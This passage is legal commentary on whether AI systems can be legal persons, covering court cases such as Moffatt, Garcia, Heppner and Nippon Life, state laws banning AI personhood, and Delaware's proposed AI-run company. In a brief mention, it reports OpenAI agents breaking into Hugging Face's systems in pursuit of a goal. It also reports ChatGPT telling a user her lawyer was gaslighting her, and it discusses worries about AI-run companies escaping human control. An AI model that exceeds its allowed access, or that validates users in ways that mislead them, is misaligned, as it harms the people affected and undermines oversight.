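The argument makes more sense for some rights than for others. It is reasonable to require duties before granting the power to make contracts, because nobody should have to do business with a party that can sue but cannot be sued. Kurki would call that power an active part of legal personhood. Protection from injury or confinement is a passive part, which infants have without bearing any duties. The court in *Lavery* applied a principle suited to contracts to a claim about confinement.

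Its footnote about humans "collectively" does not help with AI systems. The judges could take the human species for granted as the relevant group, but AI systems have no obvious equivalent, so a court would have to choose the group to which the advertising system belongs. The result would depend on that choice, because most software cannot bear duties, but all software able to keep contracts can.

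*Breheny* is simpler to apply and worse for AI systems, because its main reason excludes everything that is not human. DiFiore wrote that using habeas corpus to "extend legal personhood beyond living humans is not a matter for the courts". Happy was an animal, so the court did not need to address machines, and its broader wording is dictum as applied to them. A New York trial judge hearing an AI system's petition would almost certainly follow that wording anyway.

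### Four entities in a chatbot

On 4 March 2026 Seth Brunell, who is not a lawyer, asked the Vermont Superior Court in Montpelier for an emergency order, without first hearing from OpenAI, to stop the company from making a planned change to its software. He said he had found four entities in the software, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the change would harm or destroy them. Judge Daniel Richardson refused that evening in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026).

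Richardson set aside what he called the substantial question of whether Brunell's chat logs showed that any autonomous entities existed. Even then, he wrote, the motion "skips several ontological and legal steps". It presumed that:

- the entities are in fact autonomous beings;
- they have free will;
- they have rights that outweigh OpenAI's right to control its software and business;
- they are able to make Brunell their representative;
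- Brunell has a legal right to bring a claim for them.

Richardson did not resolve any of these points, because ordinary rules barred Brunell from suing on the entities' behalf. A person who is not a lawyer cannot bring claims on behalf of "someone/something else", and people generally cannot sue over another party's rights. Brunell had described himself as the entities' guardian, but he had no legal relationship with them and so lacked standing to make their claims. His own complaint was that he would lose contact with them and, apparently, some income. Richardson treated his access to the software as a contract matter and the lost income as something money could repair, and neither justified an emergency order.

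The ruling decided only the three emergency motions. Richardson did not dismiss the lawsuit, and said he would hold a hearing on a preliminary injunction once Brunell had formally delivered the papers to OpenAI. He did not rule that AI systems cannot have rights, or that the four entities did not exist. The ruling is a trial court's order, so it binds no other court.

His list is still likely to attract attention, but it would be a poor test for later judges to adopt. Two of the steps require more than the law requires of other plaintiffs. A company has no free will, and a baby cannot appoint a representative, but both can be parties to a lawsuit. Whether the entities are autonomous might matter to their moral status, but their standing would depend on whether the law recognised an injury to them and allowed someone to sue for it.

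Brunell had one advantage over PETA, since he had dealt with the entities he wanted to protect. But the animals were easier to identify. While Tommy's appeal was pending, the New York Appellate Division ordered his owner not to move him to Florida, and everyone knew which chimpanzee the order covered. It is much less clear what an order protecting Alara would cover. It might require OpenAI to keep the old model, to preserve Brunell's chat logs or to let him go on using both together. If the same model can produce similar characters for other users, a judge would also have to decide whether they are the same entity or different ones.

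Brunell can still sue in his own right if OpenAI's change breaks its contract with him and costs him money. He would not have to prove anything about Alara, Lyra, Kael or Ember. The usual remedy would be damages, which would not stop OpenAI from changing the software.

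## Chatbots in disputes over liability, speech and privilege

Most lawsuits involving chatbots are about something other than rights for AI systems, such as a customer's refund or a defendant's attempt to keep prosecutors from reading his notes. The question of what a chatbot is comes up because one side thinks the answer will help it. These cases help test how far the patent and copyright rulings reach, because judges who took those rulings to establish a general principle that only humans count would have reason to cite them here too.

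### A refund from Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

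In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt claimed $880 in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, without a lawyer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada had to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate, that it had not done so, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

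The decision is famous for the paragraph rejecting Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The airline had not explained why it would not be liable. Rivers wrote that it was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

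The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's paraphrase. Taken literally, the airline's argument also covered its human staff, so it did not depend on any theory about AI. It was a bad argument because companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers at work, so Moffatt would probably have won even if the chatbot had been a person.

The decision binds only Moffatt and the airline. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Lawyers still spread news of the decision through commentary, including a notice from the American law firm Manatt. The story is easy to remember, and few other rulings on chatbots existed in early 2024. As people retold it, they dropped the words "in effect". That same month a legal blog, barnoldlaw (2024), attributed to the airline "a claim that its chatbot is a discrete legal person".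 The security writer Bruce Schneier repeated the stronger version in November 2026 in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026). These commentators misstated one side's argument, unlike Bancroft Davis's headnote in *Santa Clara*, which misstated a court's holding.

A user can also lose such a case without the court ruling on the chatbot's status. Chelle and Ahmad (2026), in *AI Regulation Report*, describe a defamation suit against OpenAI in Georgia over false statements by ChatGPT. The court ruled for the company in 2025, partly because its repeated disclaimers meant that nobody could reasonably read the output as stating facts. Both courts examined what the company had done and how far a reader could trust the chatbot's output.

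### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

Sewell Setzer III killed himself at 14 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people create characters and talk to them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, under the First Amendment, which can protect speakers from paying damages for what they say.

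The company relied on the rights of its users, arguing that the First Amendment protects people's right to receive speech "regardless of its source" (Bomboy, 2025, *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 1965, when it protected Americans who wanted to receive Communist propaganda by post, without asking whether the foreign senders had rights of their own. If the right belongs to the listener, a judge does not have to decide whether a chatbot is a speaker or whether anyone at the company chose its words. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman explains that the argument also has a tactical benefit, because a company that avoids calling itself the publisher here can still deny being one when somebody sues it for defamation.

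Garcia's lawyers replied that words are speech only if someone means to express something, and that language models are "machines without sentience or cognition". They cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, a 1980s case about a cat named Blackie. His owners had trained him to make sounds resembling human speech and asked the public for contributions, and they objected when the city required a business licence. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, declined in a footnote to consider Blackie's own right to free speech, writing that he was not a "person" and joking that he could speak for himself anyway. The company answered that the footnote was humorous and did not discuss listeners.

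Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025. According to a news report published by MTSU, she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". The company's argument about listeners was therefore not enough, because the right to receive speech covers the output only if it is speech. Garcia's lawyers had made the lack of a speaker relevant again by arguing that output without one is not speech.

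Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech and the only real uncertainty is who the speaker is. The free-speech organisation FIRE argued similarly in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that protection does not weaken when people use new technology to express themselves. They are right that a broad ruling would be risky. If chatbot output were never speech, a government could forbid a chatbot to answer questions about an election, and the people asking would lose something the First Amendment normally protects. But calling the output speech would not have defeated Garcia's whole case, because Conway also allowed product defect claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, though not about the ideas it expressed.

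In a footnote, Conway wrote that the chatbot "is not a 'person'" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. Her wording closely follows the Eleventh Circuit's sentence about Blackie. Goldman calls the footnote a strawman because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot, which also makes the footnote dictum.

The company asked for permission to appeal immediately. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports that Conway refused in July because the case would continue even if the appeals court disagreed with her, and because the appeal would involve the factual allegations as well as the law. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed that the parties had agreed to settle, though Chelle and Ahmad wrote in April that the agreement was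 not yet final.

Because the case settled, the Eleventh Circuit did not rule on the speech question. Conway's order is a trial judge's preliminary ruling and binds no other court, but other plaintiffs can cite it. PETA settled only after an appeals court had heard its case, and got a precedent it did not want. Character Technologies avoided that risk by settling earlier, but gave up its chance to have Conway's order reversed.

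### Claude, ChatGPT and the lawyer's privilege

On 10 February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that one side in a case could see what the other had typed into a chatbot. The same day, a federal judge in Michigan ruled the opposite way in another case.

The New York case was the criminal prosecution of Bradley Heppner, a company executive who pleaded not guilty to defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. Federal agents later seized about 31 documents recording those exchanges. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from the other side.

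In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff rejected a claim of attorney-client privilege over Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not an attorney, which Rakoff thought was enough to defeat the claim. He added that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. The exchanges were not confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train its models on them and disclose them to the authorities. Rakoff also concluded that Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice, since Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it was not a lawyer.

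Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like "a highly trained professional" acting as the lawyers' agent. The law already extends attorney-client privilege to some outside experts, such as accountants, who help a lawyer advise a client. Rakoff's remark is dictum, but it compares Claude to a human professional for one purpose, even though he had ruled out a relationship of trust with it.

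In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc* (2026), Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her employer in Michigan. The defendants demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused because they had asked 18 days after the deadline. He said the request would have failed even if it had been on time, because the work-product doctrine protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit unless they disclose it to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and using ChatGPT did neither. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons".

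Above the Law's *The Heppner And Warner Rulings* (2026) examines whether the two decisions conflict. Their results do not, because Patti was applying the rule for civil cases, which protects material prepared by a party, while Rakoff was following appeals-court decisions that protect material in criminal cases only if a lawyer prepared it or asked for it. Disclosure also has different effects, since telling almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, while work-product protection usually survives unless an opponent is likely to see the material.

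Rakoff treated Claude as a third party with whom Heppner had shared information, while Patti treated ChatGPT as equipment. Patti's description made no difference to the outcome, because Warner could have shown her work to a human friend and kept the protection. Rakoff's may have affected his ruling on Heppner's reports. Notes that a client writes to show a lawyer can be privileged, but Rakoff refused to treat the reports that way because Heppner had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". If Claude is a tool, that reason no longer applies, and the only one left is Anthropic's access to the text.

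Critics have concentrated on this point. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company serving courts, accuse Rakoff of anthropomorphising Claude. They compare it to a word processor that stores documents online without making them public. Curl and Kshirsagar warn in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026) that his reasoning would also deny privilege to a defendant who used an AI translator.

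Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend the ruling in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, arguing that a system that holds conversations does some of what a human listener does. Their better argument is that Anthropic may train on what users type, and that researchers have extracted training text from several models, including Claude. They concede that the risk to any one user may be very small. A judge could accept this argument without treating Claude as a listener, because secrets are also at risk in a tool that may leak them.

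### "ChatGPT is not a person"

In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life and agreed not to reopen it. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she could not. According to the insurer, she uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write her own filings. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) counts 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and a subpoena.

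Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. It accused the company of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process. The *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) describes OpenAI, acting through ChatGPT, as her "legal assistant and advisor".

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, RTÉ reported. This is true, but it does not answer the complaint, because the defendant is OpenAI, and companies are legal persons. Air Canada had argued, as Rivers understood it, that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for itself. OpenAI instead denies that ChatGPT is a person, but both arguments imply that the company did not give the advice.

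OpenAI has a stronger argument that does not depend on what ChatGPT is. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), the company says Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that the judge in her own cases was responsible for dealing with bad arguments. A publisher of legal forms could say much the same, but ChatGPT gave her an opinion on her own case, which a book of forms does not do. Pierga thinks a human who did this would probably have been practising law without a licence.

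Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations practising law and an older law against unlicensed people doing so. Nippon Life relied on the older law in its case against OpenAI, though Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, considers the 1917 law the obvious fit. Nippon Life's choice makes ChatGPT's status seem more important than it needs to be.

The interference claim also raises the question of intent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent because it only predicts text. Nippon Life answers that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and that the company showed it in how it trained the model. Nippon Life also cites research suggesting that AI agents behave in ways the law associates with intent, such as persisting and adapting. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough, and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the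 outcome. A judge who accepted that test would have to make a finding about an AI system's desires, which no court did in the patent or copyright cases. The judge can avoid this by considering only what OpenAI's staff knew and wanted.

The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, according to Kalish, with no ruling on OpenAI's request.

### Whether judges cited the patent and copyright cases

Rivers, Rakoff and Patti cited no case about an AI inventor, an AI author or an animal. Rivers relied on two Canadian decisions, one on negligent misrepresentation and one on damages. Rakoff twice cited a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but only for its rulings on privilege and privacy. Patti cited cases on evidence and work product, and gave no authority for his remark that AI programs are tools. All three ruled after *Thaler v. Vidal*, and Rakoff and Patti also ruled after *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

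Three decisions are a small sample, and none came from an appeals court. Judges at this level mostly rely on what the parties give them, and both Moffatt and Warner were representing themselves. But the simplest explanation is that the judges did not need the Thaler cases. The meaning of "inventor" does not affect whether an airline was careless or whether a conversation was confidential. Journalists make the connection more readily than judges do. Before Conway ruled, Bomboy listed the copyright decision and *Garcia* in one series of cases on the limits and rights of AI.

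An old animal case influenced the arguments in *Garcia*, where the plaintiff's lawyers used the footnote about Blackie. The footnote was useful to them because it concerned the Bill of Rights and came from the appeals court that reviews Judge Conway's rulings.

Less than two months after Patti's remark, a federal court in Colorado cited it with approval. Langan and colleagues report that the citation came on 30 March 2026 in *Morgan v. V2X*, another case about a self-represented litigant's AI materials. The court protected most of the material but ordered the plaintiff to name the AI tool he had used. It also accepted that using AI "technically" discloses information to a third party, so the remark was no more necessary there than in Michigan. Lawyers can now cite two decisions for the proposition that AI programs are not persons, although the remark came with no supporting argument and neither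 court heard a serious case for the opposite view.

### Speaker, product or tool

Schneier argues that AI companies describe their systems in whatever way protects them, calling the output speech when someone tries to regulate it and blaming the machine or the user when it does harm. In 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court that the outputs of its chatbot Grok are protected speech. When Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI had blamed a change to code outside the model and issued its apology in Grok's name. Google has long told American courts that its search results are its own opinion, but when sued for defamation over an AI-written summary, it answered that the system had merely summarised the web.

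Different legal questions may require different descriptions of the same thing. A company can be a person under the Fourteenth Amendment and still have no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. A printed book is speech if the government bans it, and a product if its binding contains a poisonous dye. Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia* between the app's design and the ideas in it. Goldman considers that line illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection has merit when a character insists it is a real person, since that is both a design choice and a statement, but a missing age check is easier to separate from the content.

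This view resolves some of the apparent contradictions. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words and that its app was a service, and both claims could be true. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for calling ChatGPT a great help to litigants while denying that it gives legal advice, but a law library also helps litigants without giving legal advice. American courts also let defendants plead inconsistent defences, so a contradiction in a court filing is weak evidence of bad faith.

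The complaint is stronger when a company gives two answers to the same factual question. Nippon Life has pointed to OpenAI's account of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as "knowing" certain facts. Whether its systems know things and pursue goals is a factual question, so the company should not give one answer in an incident report and another in court. OpenAI can fairly respond that those agents differed from the chatbot Dela Torre used, and that engineers use such words loosely.

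Plaintiffs and prosecutors also change how they describe chatbots. Garcia's lawyers argued that the chatbot's words expressed nothing, while suing over the effect of those words on a boy. The prosecutors in *Heppner* denied that Claude could be anyone's lawyer, then offered its statement about legal advice as evidence.

These shifts do the most damage when they leave nobody responsible, which some legislatures have tried to prevent by statute. In negligence cases, courts can usually prevent it without new law. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care, and the answer would have been the same for a chatbot, a web page or a badly trained employee. Claims that require intent are harder because the court has to find that someone had it, and in *Nippon Life* the only candidates are OpenAI and Dela Torre.

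## What legislatures did when the question reached them

Judges in the Thaler cases and the animal cases often told the losing side to take its argument to the legislature. Legislatures have mostly left the rules on who can be an inventor or author unchanged. Several American states have instead considered whether an AI system can be a legal person, a broader question that no court had referred to them. Four have passed laws ruling out legal personhood for AI systems. Delaware is considering a law that would let an AI agent, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision, run a company.

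### How often Congress overrides a court

An override is a statute Congress passes to replace a court's reading of an earlier statute. In a 2014 article, Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge counted about 275 overrides of Supreme Court decisions between 1967 and 2011, or roughly six a year. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and became much rarer after 1998. One of the best-known later examples is the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, which overrode a 2007 decision that had limited the time workers had to sue over unequal pay.

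In *Kimble*, the Court kept a rule it could not defend on economic grounds and left Congress to fix it. That reasoning is weaker now that Congress fixes such rules less often than it used to. Congress is also unlikely to change a ruling on AI inventors. The pay ruling cost identifiable people money, and unions and women's organisations campaigned against it, but few people lose anything from *Thaler v. Vidal* because most applicants can name a human inventor. In copyright, the Copyright Office, which advises Congress, recommended leaving the law as it was.

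Neither Congress nor the British Parliament has amended its patent or copyright statutes to recognise a machine as an inventor or author. Japan's government has passed the question to a subcommittee.

### Four states rule out AI personhood

Idaho enacted the first exclusion statute in 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary opposing these laws, points out that they have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose. The laws mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood later.

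The wording differs from state to state. Under *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), no governmental entity may "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, buildings, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, animals or any other organism that is not human.

Utah's ban applies to courts, local lawmakers, agencies that make rules or decide cases, and the Utah Legislature. Including the Legislature is mostly symbolic, because one legislature normally cannot stop a later one from changing the law. A later legislature that wanted to give AI systems rights could repeal the ban in the same bill.

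The Utah statute defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another person, such as a company. This could mean the whole collection of rights or any one of them. A Utah court could perhaps let an AI system hold a bank account and nothing else under the first reading, but not under the second. A law against mistreating AI systems would probably be possible either way, since Utah punishes cruelty to animals without treating them as persons. The statute defines "land" and "body of water" but not "artificial intelligence", so a court would have to decide which software it covers.

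North Dakota excluded AI from the definition of "person" that applies throughout its statutes. The exclusion does not expressly forbid courts from recognising a right for AI under the common law or the state constitution, so it gives judges slightly more discretion than Utah's law does.

Idaho's short law covers AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Kalantry (2025) explains in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that the law preserves the status of any company or other legal entity that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. The cut-off date could cause trouble for kinds of company that other states invent later, including the one Delaware is considering.

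Kalantry, a law professor who questioned sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws, concludes that the sponsors treat human genetics as the test of personhood. She objects that this test cannot explain why companies are persons. The sponsors could have given her a better answer by pointing out that American courts have long derived a company's rights from the people in it, and that an AI system has no members. She agrees with them that AI systems should not be legal persons now, but her reason is that if an AI were the person responsible for an injury, the victim might have to sue a defendant with no money.

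### What the sponsors were responding to

The early laws do not seem to have been a response to court rulings on AI. Idaho's law dates from July 2022, a month before the Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler and several months before ChatGPT's release. AI Frontiers reports that public discussion at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights, with AI "almost an afterthought".

Campaigners for the "rights of nature" want the law to treat rivers and forests as persons, as New Zealand treats the Whanganui River. Utah state representative Brooks defended his state's law by saying that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later state representative Hunter Abell introduced a bill against legal status for non-human entities, including AI, and called it a response to "a radical,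 anti-development agenda". *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, found that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's eleven categories and its definitions.

Some sponsors did have AI in mind. Tammy Nichols, who introduced the Idaho bill, said that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". She later told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, and that giving machines the same standing as people or companies would confuse the courts. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* reports that North Dakota Representative Cole Christensen said he introduced his bill because groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out" Congress and the state legislatures.

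Copying helped these rules spread faster than they would have through precedent. A court that borrows another state's reasoning usually has to explain why it fits the case, but legislators can copy a list without explaining each item. A bill written about a river can therefore settle the status of software without anyone debating it.

The newer bills concentrate on AI, and their sponsors talk more about liability. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Schneier and his co-author Allison Stanger raise the same concern about companies that exploit the unclear status of their systems. The concern is reasonable, but banning AI personhood is an indirect way to address it. Air Canada lost its case without any such law. California has addressed the problem directly. Defendants sued there over harm caused by an AI system cannot argue that the system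 acted autonomously. That rule makes companies answer for their systems and leaves the question of personhood open.

Religion is another motive. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has said that only humans are made in God's image and that even a talking donkey would not be human. *can ai be conscious in ohio*, which summarises a study of bills in twelve states, also lists child safety as a motive. It argues that child safety is an especially weak reason, because a child attached to a chatbot will not feel differently after learning that it is not a legal person.

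### Bills that declare AI non-sentient

Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin go beyond legal status. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and forbid anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as an officer or manager of a company. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* is nearly the same and follows a similar bill from 2025.

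The declaration would have little legal effect at first, because no Ohio law currently gives AI systems anything that depends on sentience. But if someone later argued that a law protecting sentient beings covered an AI system, the judge would have to reject the claim without considering evidence that the system was sentient. A later court could decline to follow Judge Millett's remark that machines "lack minds" more easily than it could set aside a statute.

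Rost observes that legislatures often write scientific findings into law, as when they define death or intoxication. This usually works because experts broadly agree on the science, but they disagree about AI. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within ten years. Rost accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he objects that a declaration that is right today would stay in force even if the facts changed.

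The Ohio bill's practical provisions have received less attention and may matter more. One would attribute everything an AI system produces to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. This resembles the rule that Thaler's lawyers looked for in property law and the British courts refused to adopt. It could not give him an American patent or copyright, which depend on federal law, but it could settle who owns other things a machine generates, such as money it earns. The bill has no rule for deciding between the developer, the business using the system and the person operating it when they are all different.

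The bill's liability rule has the same weakness. It would hold "the owner or user who directed or employed" an AI system responsible for harm from the system, and developers liable for defects. The bill defines "owner" broadly enough to include whoever created the system. Although a company could no longer avoid liability by blaming its chatbot, it could still argue that the customer using it was responsible.

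The table lists the four laws and the main bills. None of the bills had become law by September 2026. Ohio's bill will lapse when the legislature's term ends in December unless it passes first.

| State | What it provides | Declares AI non-sentient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for AI, animals, objects or environmental elements | No | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | AI excluded from the definition of "person" | No | Law since 2023 |
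| Utah | No government body may grant or recognise personhood in AI or ten other categories | No | Law since 2024; challenged in court |
| Tennessee | No personhood for AI | – | Law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No personhood for AI | – | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | No personhood, marriage, property or company office for AI | Yes | Not enacted |
| Missouri | Much the same as Ohio | Yes | Not enacted |
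| Wisconsin | No marriage or other legal rights for AI | Yes | Not enacted |
| Washington, South Carolina | Utah's eleven categories | – | Not enacted |

### Delaware's company run by an AI agent

In June 2026 a Delaware state committee proposed a new kind of company that AI could run. More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Supporters of the proposal argue that businesses are already handing decisions to AI agents and that the law should reflect this. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

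The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), a separate legal entity able to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. An AI agent would manage the company, which could carry on any lawful business except banking, within the limits of a written statement of purpose.

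Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member. During the trial, the member would have to be a Delaware company or similar entity, not an individual. The member would have to give the AIC enough cash to start and add more whenever its capital ran short. In return, the member would get a liability shield, which would normally prevent the AIC's creditors from collecting from it. The shield would fail if the AIC was short of capital, if the member used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if the member let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

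On paper, this protects creditors better than an ordinary American limited liability company does, since such a company usually needs no minimum capital. The extent of the protection depends on the amount required, which Delaware's Secretary of State would set under the draft. A software agent can make many contracts quickly, so its debts may exceed a seemingly sufficient sum within a day.

Delaware's draft would give AI managers duties but no rights, the reverse of what Tommy's lawyers wanted for him. The draft does define "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager, and an advocate could quote that as recognition of AI personhood. But the operating agreement would bind the agent, and only the company and its member could enforce it. The member could retrain the agent or close the company, and would have to swear that it was able to shut the agent down. Nay and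 Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". Nay runs an AI company that leads the state's private partners on the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State. Under the June draft, however, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights.

The draft also deals with the problem of intent raised in Nippon Life's case against OpenAI. A court would presume that an agent knew any fact it held or could derive from its training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a careful person would have foreseen, so nobody would have to prove the software's intent. A legislature could adopt the same presumptions for ordinary chatbots without creating a new kind of company, and they may be the most useful idea in the bill.

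Each test would have to end within 24 months, and the programme would close after 30 months. The act would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, or their delegates, would choose the participants and could exempt them from state regulations if the responsible agencies agreed. Applicants could not appeal its decisions. The records companies submitted would be exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders would have to judge the experiment largely from the committee's reports.

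The proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and the legislature is not expected to consider it before 2027. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents.

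If both bills passed, an AIC's manager would be lawful in Delaware, but the appointment would be void under the wording of the Ohio bill. American courts normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so an Ohio judge might let the appointment stand. Utah's law would probably not affect an AIC, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

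In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The resolution did not change the law, and only the Commission could propose legislation. In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter that the idea was based on an exaggerated view of what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid liability.

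The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because their actions nearly always result from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. The European Union later extended its product liability rules to software. The idea of electronic personhood was easy to drop because no one had formed an electronic person, lent money to one or sued one.

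### Whether small grants lead to large ones

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that Delaware's draft is not harmless, even though it gives an AI agent very few rights. They think current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the unified, lasting experience that justifies human rights. Their argument against company-style personhood does not depend on consciousness. They expect almost any grant of rights to AI systems to lead to further grants until humans lose control.

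Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, argues that AI systems are easier to see as people than companies are, and that they can argue for their own rights. They can also be copied, so if they could vote they would soon outnumber human voters. Companies have spent centuries acquiring rights, including the right to spend money on elections, and Hoel writes that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too".

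The corporate cases partly support this argument, since corporate rights began with access to federal court and eventually extended to election spending. But courts also refused companies several rights, and their reasoning for granting the others would not help an AI system claim rights for itself.

It is also too strong to say that an AI agent running a company "inherits" the company's rights. A human chief executive decides how a company uses its rights but does not own them, and loses that control when dismissed. Delaware's draft would let the member replace the agent at any time. Still, an agent that ran a company day to day could use the company's rights in ways its owner did not notice, and the limits in the statement of purpose would help only if someone checked that the agent kept to them.

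Hoel and Aguirre point out that the draft does not guarantee human control. One AIC may not own another, but an ordinary Delaware limited liability company may own an AIC, and the draft does not require people to run that company. Nay argued in 2023 that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with nobody in charge. The application must name an individual as a contact, but that person need not control anything. Hoel and Aguirre recommend requiring natural persons to control AI systems, and adding a sentence to the Delaware bill that says so would fix this without abandoning the experiment. They also want AI systems registered and their decisions kept in a form that people can read in court.

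Laws that exclude AI systems from legal personhood can expand in the same way. In 2022, Idaho passed a short law aimed mostly at nature and animals. Within four years, legislators elsewhere were proposing laws on AI marriage, property ownership and consciousness.

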